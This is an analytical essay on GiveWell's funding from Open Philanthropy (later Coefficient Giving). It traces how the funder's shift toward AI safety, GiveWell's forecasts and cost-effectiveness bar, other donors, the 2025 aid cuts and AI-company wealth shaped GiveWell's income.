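Some critics think GiveWell should receive less or nothing. In the comments on Berger and Oehlsen's announcement, one person argued that GiveWell should get none of any additional money, up to about $1 billion, because helping farm animals was clearly better. Another started from Karnofsky's estimate that cage-free campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had guessed that a year of a chicken's life was worth between 0.00005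 and 10 human years. Together, these estimates imply that the campaigns are between 0.5 and 100,000 times as cost-effective as the top charities.

Almost all of that range favours the hens, but it doesn't measure how much money animal charities could use. The same commenter listed four recommended groups whose estimated funding gaps for 2023 add up to about $13 million, compared with the $100 million a year that GiveWell was to receive. More money would help such groups grow and new ones start, but another commenter worried that a sudden large increase could damage a movement led by activists.

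Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, and said that staff time was the main limit on its impact there. GiveWell's grants take up little of that time, so cutting the $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 would probably not have produced many more good AI grants that year. The funder could have saved the money for later AI grants, though, and donors who care most about AI or biosecurity might object that it should have gone to those fields.

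Jacob Davis made the opposite complaint in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). By his count, nearly $490 million of the funder's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. He argued that AI safety was not tractable, because nobody had a robust technical plan for safe AI, and not neglected, because Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion. In his view, the money mainly supported a closed community of effective altruist researchers and activists.

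Davis was right that AI safety received far more than global health in 2025, but his percentages are less reliable. They come from the *EA Grants Database*, which collects what funders publish. Open Philanthropy had warned that its published grants gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, partly because they generally left out other donors' money. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, not $840 million. By its own figures, AI safety and biosecurity together received $416 million, or about 40 percent, compared with the 58 percent that Davis's numbers imply. The true share could be higher, because the AI figure may exclude some policy grants.

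By the time he wrote, the funder had also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it added $3.5 billion a week later. These commitments make it hard to argue that effective altruism's largest funder is increasingly paying only for its own community.

Davis counts investment in an AI company as spending on safety when he claims that AI safety is not neglected. Tuna told Stanford PACS that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but no comparable reasons to make sure that people deploy it safely. Davis has a better case about how close-knit the community is. Berger disclosed in his March letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving funds. Such ties make outside scrutiny more important, but they do not show that the grants are poor.

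### The limits of the funder's account

The announcements are good evidence of how much the funder committed and which considerations its staff took seriously. Berger and Oehlsen told GiveWell's other donors that the 2023 cut came entirely from changes on the funder's side, including a shift towards catastrophic risks. The funder probably would not have volunteered this if it were trying to hide the role of AI safety.

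The funder's statements about the future have been much less reliable. It did not give the $500 million a year it had tentatively planned in 2021. In 2023 it warned that the new commitment might be its last large one to GiveWell, and in July 2026 it described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. Four months later it promised $3.5 billion more. These were probably honest forecasts by people whose assets and opinions kept changing, but they are a poor basis for predicting GiveWell's income.

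The staff's reasons may also differ from the donors'. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy stressed that it only recommends grants and that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved in decisions. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart had long been in global health and that she came to feel the urgency of AI only gradually. She added that global health felt no less urgent to her than before, but she did not discuss the 2023 split.

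Open Philanthropy did not publish its forecast for global health and wellbeing from before autumn 2022, or an estimate of what GiveWell would have received under the old split. Measuring what the shift towards catastrophic risks cost GiveWell would require both.

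## GiveWell's forecasts, funding gaps and search for other donors

Open Philanthropy kept its forecasts private, but GiveWell published its own, along with many of its board papers, so outsiders can compare what it expected with what it received. In November 2021, GiveWell hoped to direct $1 billion a year by 2025. GiveWell (2023) explained that this meant $500 million a year from Open Philanthropy and roughly $450 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and GiveWell extended that figure to 2025 as a best guess.

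Other donors gave $516 million in 2025, more than the 2021 plan required. GiveWell counted $100 million from the funder, a fifth of what it had hoped for, so the funder's cut accounts for the entire shortfall against that plan.

### A surplus that vanished

In the same month, GiveWell announced that it would hold over about $110 million from 2021. Hassenfeld explained this decision at his December briefing. According to GiveWell's *Assorted updates*, a paper for its board, GiveDirectly and others publicly criticised the delay, and some donors postponed their gifts or gave less. GiveWell held over much less than it had announced, because staff had miscalculated the money coming in and going out. They concluded that they had drawn needless attention to the surplus.

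In February 2022 GiveWell's forecast for the year was $766 million. By June it had fallen to between $500 million and $600 million. Staff told the board in GiveWell's *Organizational Updates* (2022) that the main cause was falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Open Philanthropy's $150 million reduction made up about 70 percent of the drop, based on the midpoint of the new range.

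Meanwhile, GiveWell's researchers were finding more to fund. In July, GiveWell (2022) announced that it was now short of money and planned to raise its bar from 6x to about 10x. It eventually raised over $600 million, slightly more than the revised forecast.

### Why the gap depends on the bar

For the same programmes, the size of a funding gap depends on the cost-effectiveness bar chosen. In July 2022 GiveWell expected to find about $750 million of grants at 6x or better, and Open Philanthropy's staff expected it to find at least $600 million at 8x or better. With an income of $500 million to $600 million, the gap was $150 million to $250 million at 6x and about zero to $100 million at 8x.

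GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fund everything it finds above it. If its forecasts are right, the funding gap above the bar should be close to zero, and a shortage of money leads to a higher bar. The bar therefore shows the effect of a funding cut better than any published gap does. In August 2023, staff told the board in *Responses to Board comments* that they had expected a bar of 6x at an income of $1 billion. They were using 10x, so GiveWell generally did not fund programmes between the two levels.

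GiveWell lowered its bar to 8x in November 2025 and to 6x in 2026, when it expected to make about $1 billion in grants. It was a year late in reaching the combination of bar and grant total it had planned for 2025, and circumstances had changed. Its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and governments had cut aid. GiveWell estimated that lowering the bar from 8x to 6x might add around $90 million in grants in 2026.

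GiveWell also tries to keep the bar steady from year to year. Spending at 10x for two years does more good than spending down to 8x in the first and being unable to afford 10x grants in the second. With Open Philanthropy's approval, GiveWell spread the funder's money from the previous two years over several more, so funding for charities fell more gradually than GiveWell's income after the 2023 cut. Staff warned the board that the cut would also make GiveWell more hesitant about grants of around $100 million, and that it was losing money it could spend on any programme it liked.

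### The forecasts of 2023

By April 2023 GiveWell had largely given up on raising $1 billion. It saw a 50 percent chance of raising between $400 million and $800 million in 2025. GiveWell said it expected less from Open Philanthropy because the funder's assets had shrunk and it had not finished reviewing how to divide money between causes such as longtermism and global health. Isabel Arjmand, who ran GiveWell's forecasting model, told a reader that the review was the main source of uncertainty, and that Open Philanthropy might give hundreds of millions of dollars a year or very little (Arjmand 2023).

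GiveWell had therefore publicly given the review as a reason for the uncertainty in its income two months before the podcast. On the podcast, Hassenfeld attributed that uncertainty to financial markets and left out the review.

The August board paper gave the medians behind the forecast for Open Philanthropy. It also gave about a 25 percent chance that Open Philanthropy's support would fall as low as $5 million in each of 2024 and 2025. The table compares these medians and the forecasts for other donors with what GiveWell later reported, in millions of dollars. Each metrics year runs from February to January.

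| Metrics year | Other donors, median forecast | Other donors, received | Funder, median forecast | Funder, amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 330 | 255 | 250 | 100 |
| 2024 | 421 | 307 | 100 | 108 |
| 2025 | 506 | 516 | 50 | 100 |

GiveWell raised $355 million in 2023, an amount it had forecast a 90% chance of exceeding, as Rasool (2025) pointed out in *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*. Much of the shortfall is due to accounting, because GiveWell counted only a third of the $300 million that Open Philanthropy promised in 2023 toward that year's total. Counting all of it would have brought the total to $555 million, close to the median forecast of $581 million. However, the $255 million from other donors was also below GiveWell's 10th percentile forecast for them, and the accounting doesn't affect that figure.

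GiveWell's whole shortfall against its 2024 forecast came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. According to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors* (Rasool, 2025), Open Philanthropy gave slightly more than the median forecast, while other donors gave $114 million less than the median forecast for them, which put them below the 25th percentile of $345 million. Open Philanthropy's growing interest in AI safety therefore cannot directly explain the shortfall.

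GiveWell's 2025 forecast was nearly exact, but its range was wide. GiveWell had estimated an 80 percent chance that other donors would give between $279 million and $815 million.

Sources differ slightly on how much donors other than Open Philanthropy gave in 2022, before the cut. The August 2023 board paper gives about $230 million and GiveWell's October announcement about $250 million, both based on unfinished accounts. The higher figure fits better with a 2022 total of over $600 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $350 million. If the higher figure is right, other donors' giving hardly grew in 2023.

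### Finding other donors

GiveWell began seriously seeking other donors in late 2017, long before the cut. In *Outreach Update for Board*, Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022) gave three reasons: donations from others had stopped growing, the top charities could use more money, and Open Philanthropy had decided to put most of its giving outside global health. Hassenfeld thus acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's choice between causes had shaped GiveWell's plans, although he and Arjmand did not mention AI. GiveWell first aimed to raise $100 million a year from other donors by the end of 2022, and it had passed that target by 2020.

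The next target was $500 million a year by 2025. One board member said she loved the ambition. The August 2023 paper calls her only Daniela, but she is almost certainly Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

Another director, Norma Altshuler, asked why GiveWell did not try to reach very large numbers of small donors. Staff answered that it would take 10,000 people giving $100 each to match one gift of $1 million, and that they knew of very few organisations that raised $100 million or more from small donors. GiveWell had also tried mass marketing, with little success. It spent $190,000 on a direct mail experiment and could trace only $40,000 in donations to it. Podcast advertising worked better, but the returns were shrinking. In the last quarter of 2020 GiveWell spent $450,000 on it and raised $1.8 million, and a year later it spent $1.2 million to raise the same amount.

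GiveWell therefore concentrated on rich donors, whose gifts are much less regular. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $53 million in 2021 after someone sent him a large quantity of a joke currency. His gift made other donors' giving appear to fall in 2022. Excluding it, their giving rose from $146 million in 2020 to $208 million in 2021 and about $230 million in 2022. Many of GiveWell's larger donors worked in technology, and staff told the board that a handful often received very large windfalls in a given year, for example when their companies went public. GiveWell had an employee write to donors every month, partly so that they would get in touch when they received a windfall.

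GiveWell reached the $500 million target. *GiveWell's 2025 Metrics and Impact* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that GiveWell raised $616 million, 84 percent of it from donors other than Coefficient Giving. The true total may be higher, since GiveWell had largely stopped trying to trace gifts people made directly to charities on its advice.

Donations through GiveWell rose by $240 million in 2025, and people giving at least $1 million accounted for $208 million of that increase. There were 39 such donors, who gave $360 million in total. GiveWell had become much less dependent on a single fortune, but it relied on these donors and Coefficient Giving for about three quarters of the money it raised.

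### What the aid cuts changed

The funder's decisions changed how much money GiveWell had to give, while the foreign aid cuts of 2025 changed how much was needed. According to Coefficient Giving (2026), total aid fell by more than 20 percent in 2025, and forecasters expect health aid in 2030 to be over 25 percent below its 2024 level.

GiveWell responded directly to the aid cuts with 25 grants worth $53 million in its 2025 metrics year, about 13 percent of the $418 million in grants it approved. More than half went to preventing malaria. Some of the money was in guarantees, which let malaria campaigns go ahead while governments decided whether to pay. The United States later restored part of its malaria funding, while other areas suffered larger cuts, as Hassenfeld and GiveWell's research director discussed in GiveWell's *Taking Lessons from a Year of Aid Cuts into 2026* (2025). GiveWell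 spent around $50 million more on urgent gaps in the first half of 2026.

When governments abandon good programmes, more candidates clear any given bar, so GiveWell would have to raise its bar if its income were fixed. It lowered the bar twice instead, so its expected income must have grown faster than the supply of strong grants its researchers could find, even after the largest shock to aid in decades. GiveWell had not necessarily filled the gaps, since its staff could assess only some of the affected programmes.

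### AI companies as a source of money for bed nets

The donors GiveWell hopes to reach next include people made rich by AI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion, Berger told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Asked how much would come through Coefficient Giving, Berger said "we have basically no idea".

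Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) notes that some of the people becoming rich from AI have given through GiveWell for years, but nobody knows when they will give or to which causes.

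If GiveWell received 1 percent of $37 billion a year, it would get $370 million, more than all its donors apart from Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. If AI shares halved in value, the same 1 percent would bring in $185 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Funding for bed nets may soon depend on them too, so a fall in AI shares could reduce funding for global health and AI safety at once.

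In October 2026, Coefficient Giving pledged equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which also ties its AI work directly to malaria. The charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI policy, and that it passes on the shares immediately so that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies.

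The pledge will not produce cash for some time, and the Against Malaria Foundation warned that its value was uncertain. The foundation had recently said it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so it should be able to spend whatever it receives. The pledge is a way to avoid conflicts of interest, and giving the shares to almost any independent charity would have done the same, so it is weak evidence of how the funder ranks malaria against AI safety.

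### Whether one funder can give too much

Coefficient Giving has promised $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Its share of GiveWell's income fell from about 58 percent in 2022 to 16 percent in 2025. If other donors give as much in 2027 as they did in 2025, the $1.5 billion for core grantmaking alone will raise that share to about 74 percent. Adding half of the $2 billion for malaria would raise it to 83 percent.

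Other donors who see that a billionaire couple has paid for this year's nets may reasonably give elsewhere, especially now that GiveWell's bar is much lower than in 2023. GiveWell anticipated this concern, saying that near-term needs "far surpass our fundraising expectations" and promising to tell donors if it came to think they had better options.

That reply is only partly convincing. GiveWell pointed to the more than four million young children who die each year in low- and middle-income countries, but these deaths show need and don't show that there are grants above 6x ready to fund. GiveWell raised $189 million more than it directed in 2025, and by late November 2026 the funder had paid out little more than a third of that year's $1 billion. GiveWell has a reason to hold money, because it now plans to start each year with enough to cover all of that year's grants. It is also finding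 much larger projects. It has committed up to $214 million for malaria vaccines through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and investigated Coefficient Giving's grant for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Past changes in Open Philanthropy's support do not show a clear pattern of crowding out. When it tripled its giving in 2021, other donors also gave more, even excluding Buterin. Arjmand and Hassenfeld thought press coverage of the increase had attracted new donors. When Open Philanthropy cut its support in 2023, other donors did not quickly replace the money. They gave 68 percent more in 2025, when GiveWell did not expect Open Philanthropy's support to continue after that year, but aid cuts were also in the news. All of these changes in funding were far smaller than $4.5 billion.

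Dependence seems to be the more serious danger. GiveWell expanded its research after 2021, hoping for $1 billion a year, and then lost most of its largest donor's support. It is expanding again and hopes to grow well beyond that amount. The new commitments are firmer than the tentative plan of 2021, and they give GiveWell until the end of 2028 to find other money. But if much of that money comes from AI shares, having more donors will protect GiveWell less than if their wealth came from different sources.

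### Amounts, timing and motives

GiveWell's accounts are reliable on how much it received and reasonably reliable on when, though the timing needs care. GiveWell counted $100 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 but used $128 million of the funder's money for grants that year, some of it committed earlier. For 2024, GiveWell counted $108 million, while Open Philanthropy reported $87 million.

GiveWell's accounts contain much less information about why people gave. Donations through GiveWell from sources other than Open Philanthropy grew by $104 million between 2020 and 2021, and staff could trace only about $10 million of that to their own outreach. The surge of 2025 may reflect the aid cuts, rising share prices, better fundraising or early AI wealth, but GiveWell's published figures do not sort donors by motive or industry. The figures also cannot show what Open Philanthropy would have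 given if it had never funded AI safety, and they do not include donors who hear about the $4.5 billion and support an animal charity instead.
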